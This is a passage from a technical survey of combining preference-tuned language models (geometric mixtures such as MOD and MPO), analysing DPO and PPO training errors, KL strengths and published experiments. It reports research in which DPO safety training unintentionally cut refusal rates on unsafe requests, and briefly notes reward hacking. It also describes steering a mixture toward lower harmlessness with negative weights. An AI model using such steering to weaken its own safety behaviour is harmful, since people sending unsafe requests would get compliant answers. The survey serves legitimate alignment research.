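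DPO runs are usually short. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train for one pass over about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 480 steps. They choose β and the learning rate by the loss on held-out data. Stopping early keeps the gaps finite, but it also means that the nominal β doesn't reliably indicate the realized KL strength. The exponents w_iβ_i, which correct for unequal KL strengths, can therefore be wrong even when developers report every β_i accurately.

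Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as (βG − 1/2)², so the target gap for a unanimous pair is 1/(2β), or 5 at β = 0.1. In experiments with *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a small testbed for training methods, DPO needed a larger β to remain stable, while IPO was less sensitive to the choice of β.

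IPO has a different ideal policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's exact optimum has the usual exponential form, but the reward is the probability that a response beats one drawn from the distribution used to collect comparisons. Two developers with the same annotators but different sets of comparison responses would therefore get different components.

### Likelihood displacement

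DPO can increase the gap between two responses while lowering the probability of both. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. This fall is not always an error. In the three-response example, the first objective ranks C above B, but at β = 1/4 the ideal component 1 still lowers C from 33% to 24%, because A is better than both. Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to a worse response.

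Razin and colleagues tested this in a very simple setting. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, fine-tuned the model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. Each row averages the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained include |
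|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The change in the first row is harmless, but some of the others are changes to an answer with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors that the model uses to score tokens. DPO moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected answers. When the two answers are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may favor an unrelated or opposite word.

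*Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives another reason why rejected responses dominate training. If the preferred response starts at a probability of 0.4, its log-ratio can rise by at most log(1/0.4), or 0.92, while the rejected response's log-ratio can fall without limit. To reach a gap of 29 between the two log-ratios, training would have to cut the rejected response's probability by a factor of more than a trillion. Long responses start with tiny probabilities, so the preferred one's log-ratio can rise much further.

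Displacement also occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of answers to unsafe requests, labeled refusals as better, and trained two chat models on the pairs with DPO. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another and moved probability to answers that complied.

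Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar internal representations prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has improved benchmark results.

### When the reference prefers the rejected response

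Yuan and colleagues studied pairs in which the reference checkpoint gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They found that about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, were like this, even when the reference had already been trained on preferences.

When the reference prefers the rejected response, DPO's gradient can shrink while the model still ranks that response higher. Suppose β = 1 and the reference's log-probability for the preferred response is 3 lower than for the rejected one. Once training has reduced this difference to 1, the gap is G = 2, and the gradient's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs, so the model keeps learning from them.

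When both methods started from the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint, HyPO gave the preferred response a higher probability on 60.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. HyPO also won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO judged by GPT-4. The experiment used β = 0.01, at which the gradient's weight doesn't fall to 0.12 until the gap reaches 200, so it is unclear how much of DPO's low score came from the gradient shrinking too early.

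A KL-regularized optimum is supposed to retain part of the reference's ranking, so for mixing, the behavior that HyPO corrects may not be an error. If the reward difference in the example is 2, meaning that 88% of people prefer the better response, the ideal policy has exactly the ranking at which DPO's gradient shrank. A fully trained HyPO model would have a log error of 3 on that pair, which makes it the wrong component for the geometric mixture, even though it might well be the better model to use alone.

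### How well the implicit reward predicts new preferences

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with separately trained reward models. Both fitted the training preferences about equally well. On five test sets that differed from the training data, the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response, and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

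*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, shows a larger difference. The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO picked the right response in 55.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Four explicit reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored from 62% to 70%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They trained the same GPT-2-large model either with DPO or as an explicit reward model, using the same 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. As the amount of data shrank, the explicit reward model did better than the DPO model on both general quality and safety.

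Accuracy measures only whether the implicit reward ranks two responses correctly. Doubling every difference in implicit reward leaves accuracy unchanged, but it halves the model's realized KL strength and doubles its influence in a mixture. High accuracy therefore does not rule out large log errors, although low accuracy is evidence of them.

### Where PPO's errors come from

PPO's reward model and its policy training both add errors. If the reward model gives R̂ instead of the true reward R, even a perfectly trained policy has log-probabilities that are off by (R̂ − R)/β, up to a constant. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.5 becomes a log-probability error of 5.

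The policy may also fall short of the optimum for R̂. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how PPO uses the reward score, the KL penalty and a learned value model to estimate each token's advantage, or how much better the token did than expected. An inaccurate value model makes these estimates noisier, and can bias them if training relies on its predictions instead of rewards observed later in the response.

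PPO then compares each token's new probability with its probability when the response was sampled. It clips their ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so moving further in the favored direction does not improve the objective. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, making a token 10,000 times more likely takes about 50 rounds of sampling. Clipping slows training but does not move the optimum, because at the ideal policy R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response, so no response has an advantage over another.

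Developers often stop training before that point to avoid reward hacking. A model stopped early usually stays closer to its reference than its β implies, so its realized KL strength is higher than its nominal one.

PPO also learns slowly about responses that it rarely generates. With one adjustable score per response, following the exact gradient of J changes the score of y at the rate

−β·π(y)·(b(y) − E_π[b])

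so corrections are proportional to the response's current probability. At β = 0.1, halving the error on a response with a steady probability of 50% takes about 14 units of training time (learning rate times steps). For a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 69,000.

This matters for the counterexample in Theorem 7, where component 1 produces the vague reply C far too often and the refusal B far too rarely. Both probabilities are wrong by the same factor, but PPO would at first correct C's probability about 10,000 times as fast as B's, because the component produces C that much more often. PPO would gradually remove the extra vague replies, but in a run of ordinary length it would probably never sample B, so it could not correct B's probability. Shared parameters might help if training on similar responses also made B more likely.

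### Whether the KL term has the intended gradient

The calculation above assumes that the training program follows the gradient of J. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that some common programs do not. Because no program can sum over every response, it estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. One estimate, K1, is log(π/π_ref) for each token. Another, K3, is r − 1 − log r, where r = π_ref/π. Both are correct on average, but their gradients depend on whether the program adds them to the reward or directly to the loss:

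| Estimate | Added to the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Average gradient of zero, often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Biased gradient, stable training |

These results apply when the model trains on its own fresh samples. Standard PPO adds the penalty to the reward, which gives the correct gradient with K1. PPO also reuses samples from a slightly older version of the model, so its estimate omits the divergence between the two versions. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that clipping already limits this divergence.

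With K1 in the loss, β has no systematic effect. The model is in effect trained without a KL penalty, and its realized KL strength depends on when training stops. The reported β does not measure that strength, so it cannot be used to correct the exponents.

K3 in the loss is the usual choice for GRPO. Shah and colleagues show that it penalizes the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), at each token, instead of the intended KL(π‖π_ref). This changes the formula for the optimum. If every response is a single token, the optimum is

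π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − R(y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, component 1 would ideally produce B about once in a million responses, but with K3 in the loss it produces B 2.3% of the time. The effect on the equal mixture is much larger. The ideal policy produces C 97% of the time, and a model retrained on the average reward with the K3 penalty would produce it 85% of the time. The geometric mixture of the two K3 components produces it only 26% of the time, even though both are perfectly trained for the objective that the program actually optimized.

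Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward gave Qwen higher accuracy than putting K3 in the loss, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These gains do not measure how close either model came to its ideal policy.

### Comparisons with a known optimum

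Shi, Song and colleagues compare PPO-style training and DPO by the value their policies achieve on the true regularized objective, J. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, both reach the ideal policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the ideal policy. If only the policy network is too limited, PPO-style training finds the best policy the network can represent, but DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO can still reach the ideal policy, but PPO-style training may not.

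They argue that the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model only has to score complete responses. To produce the ideal policy token by token, a network must also account for the reward of every possible continuation and its probability under the reference model, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

They make this precise for two-token responses with d features, only k of which affect one part of the reward. With n preference pairs, the explicit reward model's average squared error is of order k·log(d)/n, compared with d/n for DPO. Ignoring constants, the explicit model's error is about a third of DPO's when d = 1,000 and k = 50. This advantage depends on an estimator that restricts the number of features it uses. The efficient estimator they analyze has a weaker guarantee, √(k·log(d)/n), which is larger than d/n at the sample sizes where their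 lower limit for DPO applies.

Shi, Song and colleagues tested the predictions with GPT-2-large, treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, training on that reward beat an online version of DPO. When they trained on a weak reward model instead, DPO won. Both results match the theory, but they compare the trained policies with each other, not with the ideal policy.

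*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) comes closer to measuring a component's error. It estimates the KL divergence between a trained model and its target distribution in both directions, using bounds on the target's log Z. The bounds come from sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and resamples the promising ones. For PPO, the two divergences were about 1.0 and 1.3 in one test, 1.0 and 0.9 in another, and 19 and 14 in a third. In the Theorem 7 counterexample, each component's divergence from its ideal policy is only 0.09. The measured divergences are totals, so they do not show which responses the errors fall on, and the tests did not use full-size chat models.

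### Which responses the errors fall on

The L²/2 bound needs log errors that are small for every response. Neither training method gives much reason to expect this, since DPO leaves responses outside its pairs undetermined and PPO hardly corrects those it rarely samples. That leaves the bound based on component regret, whose coverage ratios can be huge.

Some errors affect common responses, as with the Llama model that stopped refusing most unsafe requests, or a PPO model that exploits a mistake in its reward model. Developers can find these errors by reading outputs, and may then retrain or discard the model. The errors that remain in released models are therefore more likely to affect responses that testers seldom see.

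The three-response example shows how ordinary DPO training could leave such errors. Suppose C is a vague reply that both groups of annotators would dislike, but the data compare only A with B. One group always prefers A and the other always prefers B. With a uniform reference and one adjustable score per response, training might stop when component 1 has probabilities in the ratio 100 : 0.01 : 1 and component 2 has 0.01 : 100 : 1. Each component produces its group's favorite 99% of the time and C only 1%, but their equal mixture produces C a third of the time. Pairs that compared C with A or B would have lowered C's probability, but neither developer had much reason to collect them, because C rarely appeared in either model's output.

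## What experiments with mixed models have shown

In published tests, mixed models usually give sensible trade-offs when their components share a reference checkpoint. But these tests don't measure how far the mixed policy falls short of the ideal policy, and no published experiment appears to have deliberately mismatched KL strengths or reference checkpoints. The evidence on mismatched components comes mostly from a few mixtures of TÜLU models that differ in several ways at once.

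### Components that share a reference checkpoint

Shi and colleagues first tested MOD in 2024, on models released in 2023. In three of their tasks, all the components started from the same checkpoint:

| Task | Reference checkpoint | Components | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on summaries | PPO models for summary quality and faithfulness | 2,000 |
| Helpful Assistant | LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on dialogues | PPO models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor | 2,000 |
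| Safety | Alpaca-7B | DPO models for better answers and safer answers | 200 |

The two PPO tasks used the same publicly available reward models for training and for scoring the output, so a mixture could score well by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. The safety task avoids this problem because its DPO models were trained on preference pairs and two separate reward models scored the results.

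For the summaries, Shi and colleagues varied the first weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared MOD with parameter merging, which averages the components' parameters using the user weights, and with retraining on the weighted reward. In the PPO tasks, they retrained with a new PPO run for each set of weights. In the safety task, they used MODPO, a version of DPO that takes one objective's reward from an already trained component and learns the other objective from preference pairs.

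MOD generally did better than both merging and retraining on the summarization task. In the Helpful Assistant task it beat merging for every pair of objectives, but retraining balanced harmlessness and humor better. In the safety task MOD generally beat merging and did slightly worse than MODPO.

Beating parameter merging is a fairly weak test, because merging can fail for reasons unrelated to the rewards. In a smaller experiment with T5-large models, Shi and colleagues flipped the signs of two parameter matrices in the last two layers of one component model. The model uses only the product of these matrices, so the flip changed neither its output nor any mixture of its probabilities, but it made the merged models noticeably worse.

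The best-known figure from these experiments is a 12.8% improvement over merging when the user weights helpfulness, harmlessness and humor equally. These are the scores behind it:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness model | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humor model | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
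| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merging, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The improvement, from 0.39 to 0.44, is small compared with the differences among the components. The percentage improvement also depends on where zero falls on each reward model's scale. Adding 1 to every score would reduce it to 3.6% without changing any of the policies.

Shi and colleagues tested ten sets of weights that included all three objectives. MOD had the higher weighted score in seven, and merging did in three. Helpfulness had a weight of at least 0.4 in all three sets where merging scored higher.

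### What reward scores leave out

The humor model and the harmlessness model each have a higher average reward than the equal mixture. This could happen even if every component were perfect, because the ideal policy maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty, and the table shows only the reward. The humor model's advantage is 0.22, so at β = 0.1 the mixture would be the better policy if its KL divergence from the reference checkpoint were at least 2.2 lower. The mixture is probably closer to the reference, because the components' changes partly cancel. But Shi and colleagues could not measure the divergence of their greedy decoder, so nobody knows whether the difference is large enough.

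If training and sampling were exact, mixing and retraining at the same β would produce the same policy and the same scores. MOD scored higher than retraining on summaries and lower on harmlessness with humor, so in each case at least one method missed the ideal policy. We can't tell which from the scores, because a policy can also earn more reward by moving further from the reference.

Retraining can also fail, so a retrained model is not a reliable stand-in for the ideal policy. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) retrained LLaMA-2-7B separately for each set of weights and used the results as an upper-bound reference for methods that combine existing models. On a task that balances harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, retraining covered the widest range of trade-offs, but its results collapsed in the region of high harmlessness.

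Researchers often plot average scores on two objectives against each other, with one point for each set of weights. The outer edge of these points is called the Pareto frontier. *PARM* (2025) defines two numbers that summarize such results. Hypervolume is the area or volume of the region of scores that the tested policies beat, measured from a fixed low score. The mean inner product is the average weighted reward when each policy is scored with the weights that produced it.

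Hypervolume is a poor way to detect mismatched KL strengths. If two components have different values of β, equal user weights might act like weights of 5/6 and 1/6, as in the earlier example. But a user who tries every weight from 0 to 1 still covers the full range of trade-offs. The points fall in different places along the frontier, but hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which point. The mean inner product is more sensitive to this error because it is calculated with the user's weights.

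A smooth trade-off is also weak evidence that the component models are good. As a user raises the weight of the first of two mixed models, the average of log(π_1/π_2) over the mixture's responses can never fall, because its rate of change equals the variance of that log-ratio. This holds for any two models, however badly trained. If the first model's probabilities are even loosely related to helpfulness, the helpfulness score will probably rise too.

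Researchers could better compare the mixture with the retrained model by sampling each token from the rescaled product instead of always taking the most probable one. They could then compute the exact probability of each generated response, use it to estimate the KL divergence from the reference checkpoint, and subtract the KL penalty from the reward. This gives the objective, J, which they could also calculate for the retrained model. If the retrained model scored higher, the mixture would fall short of the ideal policy by at least the difference, because the ideal policy scores at least as high as any retrained model.

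### Components that stopped training early

One experiment by Shi and colleagues used deliberately undertrained components. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for several qualities of an answer, and then used DPO to train separate models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They stopped each run after three epochs (passes over the data) to see how MOD performs when its components are suboptimal. A reward model scored the answers to 200 prompts on five qualities, including two that no component was trained for:

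| Policy | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 66.7 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 59.0 |
| Complexity model | 65.5 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 58.5 |
| Verbosity model | 63.1 | 40.5 | 44.9 | 57.0 |
| MOD, equal weights | 67.3 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 59.5 |
| Merging, equal weights | 65.9 | 39.5 | 41.9 | 57.8 |

The components had barely specialized. The verbosity model and the complexity model scored within a tenth of a point of each other on verbosity. MOD scored higher than every component on every quality, including the one that component was trained for. The components' training errors may have been partly independent, so that averaging reduced them. But the differences were less than one point on 200 prompts and could also be due to chance.

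Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with components trained under three other divergences, for which MOD generally uses different mixing formulas. MOD beat merging in all three cases, but in two of them the best single component had a higher average than MOD.

These results suggest that mixing can still work when the components are undertrained. The experiment has no fully trained components for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much undertraining reduces performance. Early stopping also raises the components' realized KL strength.

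### Weights outside the range from 0 to 1

Shi and colleagues also used the two safety components to steer away from harmlessness. They raised the weight on helpfulness above 1 and gave harmlessness a negative weight, keeping the sum at 1. The last column below subtracts the harmlessness score from the helpfulness score:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Difference |
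|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.28 | −8.26 | 15.54 |
| (2, −1) | 7.45 | −11.96 | 19.41 |
| (3, −2) | 8.59 | −13.47 | 22.06 |
| (4, −3) | 8.68 | −13.78 | 22.46 |
| (5, −4) | 7.49 | −14.88 | 22.37 |

Harmlessness falls at every step, as intended. Helpfulness rises from 7.28 to 8.68, then drops to 7.49 at the most extreme weights, even though the weight on helpfulness is still increasing. Parameter merging fails much sooner and produces no meaningful text from (3, −2) onward.

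Large weights of opposite sign can greatly amplify training errors. If the two components' log errors are independent and equally large, the combined error at (5, −4) is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4, times the error of one component. If the errors are identical, they mostly cancel, and the combined error is the same as that of one component. The amplification therefore depends on how similar the two DPO models' errors are, which the experiment doesn't measure.

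The drop in helpfulness doesn't prove that errors are responsible, because the weighted reward at (5, −4) also rewards lower harmlessness. The exact theory gives a more direct test. Let p be the ideal policy at (4, −3) and q the ideal policy at (5, −4). Policy p scores at least as well as q on p's objective, and q scores at least as well as p on q's objective. Adding these inequalities cancels the KL penalties and shows that the helpfulness reward minus the harmlessness reward must be at least as large under q as under p.

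In the table, this difference falls by 0.09 at the last step, which is technically a violation but too small to mean much with 200 prompts. The test is also approximate, because the reward models used to score the answers were not the ones used to train the components, and MOD always picked the top token. To test whether amplified errors caused the drop, researchers could retrain a model on the reward 5R_1 − 4R_2 or repeat the experiment with better-trained components.

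### Mixing a coding model with two larger chat models

The TÜLU experiment comes closest to how a user might combine models found online. Shi and colleagues mixed CodeTÜLU-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for coding by supervised fine-tuning, with two 13-billion-parameter DPO models. TÜLU-2-HH was trained on preferences about safety, and TÜLU-2-Ultra on preferences about general quality.

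The tests are BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, GSM, a set of grade-school math problems, and ToxiGen, which measures toxic output. Codex@1 is the percentage of programming problems that the model solves on its first attempt. Lower scores are better on ToxiGen only. The weights are in the order coding, HH, Ultra:

| Model or weights | Codex@1 | GSM | BBH | ToxiGen |
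|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU-2-7B | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| TÜLU-2-HH-13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| TÜLU-2-Ultra-13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues report that, compared with only the 7B coding model, the last mixture nearly eliminates toxicity and improves the other three scores by 7.9% to 33.3%. The largest of these three improvements is on GSM, where the mixture scores 44 and the coding model 33, but both 13B models score higher than the mixture. Compared with the best single model for each task, the mixture is better on BBH and perhaps on coding, but about 11% worse on GSM.

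Some of the coding results are uncertain because the test appears to have been small. The mixtures' percentages are consistent with a test of 164 problems, the size of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. At that size, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the mixture's 3.4-point lead over the coding model could easily be chance. The equal mixture scored 21.95%, lower than all three components. It solved only seven fewer problems than the weaker chat model, but its gap of almost 20 points to the coding model is too large to be chance.

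The BBH improvement is much more reliable. The scores are consistent with a test of 1,080 questions, which would make the standard error about 1.5 points, and the equal mixture beats the best component by more than 6 points. This doesn't show that the KL-regularized formula is correct, because averaging the predictions of several models can improve accuracy even when the models were trained on unrelated objectives.

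Shi and colleagues also mixed the coding model with TÜLU-2-HH alone. Their table names the HH model first, but the scores make much more sense if the first weight belongs to the coding model, as they do here:

| Weight on the coding model | BBH | GSM | Codex@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55 | 48.5 | 28.66 |
| 0.5 | 56.39 | 47.5 | 36.59 |
| 0.75 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 43.29 |

In this pair, the coding score rises steadily with the coding model's weight. Interpolating between the first two rows gives a score of about 31 at a weight of one third. The equal mixture of three models also gives the coding model a weight of one third, but it scores 22. Replacing half of the HH model's share with the Ultra model therefore seems to have lowered the coding score by about 9 points, even though the Ultra model is slightly better at coding than the HH model.

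The different starting checkpoints and the coding model's lack of a known β could both have distorted the balance, as described earlier. The models may also prefer different ways of writing the same program, in which case choosing one token at a time could combine parts of incompatible solutions into code that none of the models would have written alone. The experiment cannot separate these possible explanations because the models differ in size, training method and data, and there is no retrained model for comparison.

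The benchmarks also differ from the rewards in the theory. No component was trained to maximize Codex@1, so even an ideal mixture could score lower on it while improving the weighted reward. Shi and colleagues say they chose the three sets of weights without careful selection. The results still suggest testing each mixture directly, because someone looking only at the component scores would not have predicted the equal mixture's weakness at coding.

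### Later studies that use MOD as a baseline

In 2026, Kong and colleagues compared MOD with several newer methods on three tasks. All their components were adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of one frozen LLaMA-2-7B model, so the starting checkpoints matched. They used 11 sets of weights for the two-objective task and 21 for the two three-objective tasks.

On the two-objective task, which balances helpfulness against safety, the results for MOD and merging fell on the same curve between the two components. Merging was the strongest overall of the existing methods that let users change the weights without retraining, whereas Shi and colleagues found that MOD generally did better. Kong and colleagues ran merging with three random seeds but MOD only once, so a small difference between them would not be reliable. Together, the two studies suggest that MOD's advantage over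 merging depends on the task and the components.

Their own method adjusts how the components combine for each prompt and each layer. In a related experiment, they found that using the user weights directly as merging coefficients lost up to 24.7% of the reward that better coefficients could achieve. That experiment merged parameters and measured reward without a KL penalty, so it does not show that the user weights are the wrong exponents for MOD.

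MOD did far worse in a second comparison from 2026, *Swiss-Knife*. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues trained DPO adapters for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on Qwen2.5-7B. They tested seven sets of weights on 120 prompts, and a larger Qwen model graded the answers. The overall score was the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any one of them is low. MOD scored 0.474, merging 0.708 and the unmodified model 0.750. MOD refused 66.6% of the prompts, compared with 29.9% for the unmodified model.

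It would be easy to read this as evidence that mixing the adapters caused the refusals, but the results with all the weight on one objective suggest otherwise:

| All weight on | MOD | Merging | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.494 | 0.688 | 0.767 |
| Honesty | 0.458 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| Harmlessness | 0.473 | 0.543 | 0.747 |

At these weights, MOD and merging both reduce to a single adapter, so their scores should differ only by chance. The unmodified model doesn't use the weights, and its score varies by only 0.030 across all seven settings, which gives a rough idea of the variation due to chance. The gaps between MOD and merging are larger, ranging from 0.07 to 0.26. Something besides mixing must therefore differ between the two programs, so the low MOD scores are weak evidence about mixing itself.

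The same study has more useful evidence about unequal influence. Karmakar and colleagues' own method generates seven candidates for the next step of an answer and uses the adapters' implicit rewards to choose among them. Across the candidates, the helpfulness adapter's implicit reward varied 4.5 times as much as the honesty adapter's, and the harmlessness adapter's varied 6.4 times as much. Karmakar and colleagues calculate that equal weights would give harmlessness 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%.

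A geometric mixture of these adapters would probably have a similar imbalance, because it combines the same log-ratios. Dividing each user weight by the spread of the corresponding adapter's log-ratios would give exponents of about 0.11 for harmlessness, 0.16 for helpfulness and 0.73 for honesty. The honesty adapter would then dominate the product even though it moved the least from the base model, so noise in its training would affect the mixture most.

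Karmakar and colleagues tested a similar correction in their own method by dividing each adapter's rewards by their spread across the candidates. On a smaller set of 60 prompts, the overall score was 0.741 with the correction and 0.524 without it. The correction improved honesty and quality but hardly changed safety. This fits the prediction that the honesty adapter had too little influence. However, removing the correction also upset the balance between the adapters' rewards and another part of the selection rule, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from unequal influence among the objectives.

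Even with the correction, changing the weights had little effect. Across the seven settings, the overall score varied by 0.028, about as much as the unmodified model's score did. The correlation between the weight on an objective and the score on that objective was 0.21, which is not statistically significant with so few settings.

### The missing controlled experiment

These later studies compare MOD with other methods but don't test its assumptions. *Merge and Guide* (2025), for example, calls MOD the most relevant earlier work and proposes adjusting a merged model's output with value models, which estimate how good a partial answer is likely to become. The 2026 studies use base models from 2023 and 2024, so they offer no evidence about mixtures of newer models.

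A controlled test of mismatched KL strengths would keep the starting checkpoint, data and training method fixed and change only β. Researchers could train a helpfulness model at β = 0.1 and a harmlessness model at β = 0.5, then mix them with equal weights. If each model exactly optimized its own objective, the mixture would match a model trained with weights of 5/6 on helpfulness and 1/6 on harmlessness at a KL strength of about 0.17. Comparing the mixture with one model trained at those settings and another trained at equal weights would show which it resembles more.

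A test of different starting checkpoints could use the same design, with β fixed and one component retrained from a second checkpoint. Neither experiment needs much computing power. Shi and colleagues' DPO runs for 7B models took about three hours each on two graphics cards, so the components for both tests could be trained within a day or two.

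## Corrections when the training error is unknown

DPO and PPO leave errors that have no formula, so changing the exponents or dividing out the references cannot remove them. A developer can still choose the weights from data, sample the mixture more accurately, or train further. But by Theorem 7, no method can reliably reduce these errors without new information about the rewards.

### Choosing the weights from data

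MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, is for a developer who has no user weights and wants to maximize the lowest score across objectives. A policy π scores β·log Z_i − β·KL(π‖π_i*) on objective i, where π_i* is the ideal component for that objective. Wang and colleagues normalize the rewards, which removes the first term and leaves −β·KL(π‖π_i*). The objective with the lowest score is then the one whose ideal component is farthest from π.

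They prove that the best policy is a geometric mixture. Its weights minimize the average over prompts of log Z_w, where Z_w is the sum over all responses of the product of the π_i(y)^(w_i). MPO finds these weights by mirror descent, starting from equal weights and repeating three steps:

1. Sample a prompt, then sample m responses to it from the reference checkpoint.
2. Compute every component's probability for each response, and use these to estimate how log Z_w would change with each weight.
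3. Multiply each weight by exp(−η × its derivative), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The output is the average of the weights over all steps. Wang and colleagues use 40 responses per step and η = 0.02. Their formula for Z_w divides each component's probability by the reference's, which is necessary because the responses come from the reference. The printed algorithm leaves out this division, so running it as printed would count the reference twice and give different weights.

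For a single prompt, the solution has a simple geometric meaning. The derivative of log Z_w with respect to w_i is E_p[log π_i(y)], where p is the mixed policy. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one component to another can't lower log Z_w, so this derivative must be the same for every component with positive weight. And since

KL(p‖π_i) = E_p[log p(y)] − E_p[log π_i(y)]

and the first term is the same for every i, the mixture is equally far from every component with positive weight. It is no farther from any component with zero weight. With many prompts and a single set of weights, the same holds for the average distances.

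This rule does not account for how good a component is. If the untouched reference checkpoint is added as a third component in the three-response example, it gets zero weight, because the equal mixture of the other two is 0.13 away from each of them and only 0.02 from the reference. That happens to be sensible. But a damaged model far from the others would get substantial weight, and adding a copy of a good model would not reduce that weight, because the search gives two identical components the same total weight as one.

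Suppose component 1 undervalues response C, with probabilities in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1 instead of 4 : 1 : 3, while component 2 is exact. MPO gives the flawed component a weight of 0.53, and the mixture's probabilities are about (0.37, 0.34, 0.30), with C still last. The mixture has the same KL divergence, 0.19, from each supplied component, as the rule requires. But its actual losses are 0.15β on the first objective and 0.19β on the second, while the ideal policy would lose 0.13β on each.

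Wang and colleagues prove that the search converges. One part of the remaining error in log Z_w shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, and the other shrinks only with m. Under a further condition on the curvature of log Z_w, they also bound the KL divergence between the mixture at the best weights and the mixture at the weights found. The bound is loose for long text because it grows with the average size of a response's log-probability. For three components and 128-token responses at one nat (the unit of natural logarithms) per token, an error of 0.0001 in log Z_w still allows a divergence of about 3.1 if the curvature constant is 1. More importantly, the guarantee covers errors in the weights but not in the components, because both mixtures use the same components.

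In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained two LLaMA 3.2-3B models with DPO to write movie reviews, one for positive sentiment and one for brevity. Their search produced a weight of 0.386 for sentiment, and that mixture did better on the max-min objective than mixtures at six evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1. A DPO model has no separate reward model, so if the objective used the components' implicit rewards, this result confirms only that the search found a good weight for the objective it was optimizing.

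The second experiment used Qwen 2.5-7B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the reference checkpoint. These are the win rates in percent, ignoring ties:

| β | Policy | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
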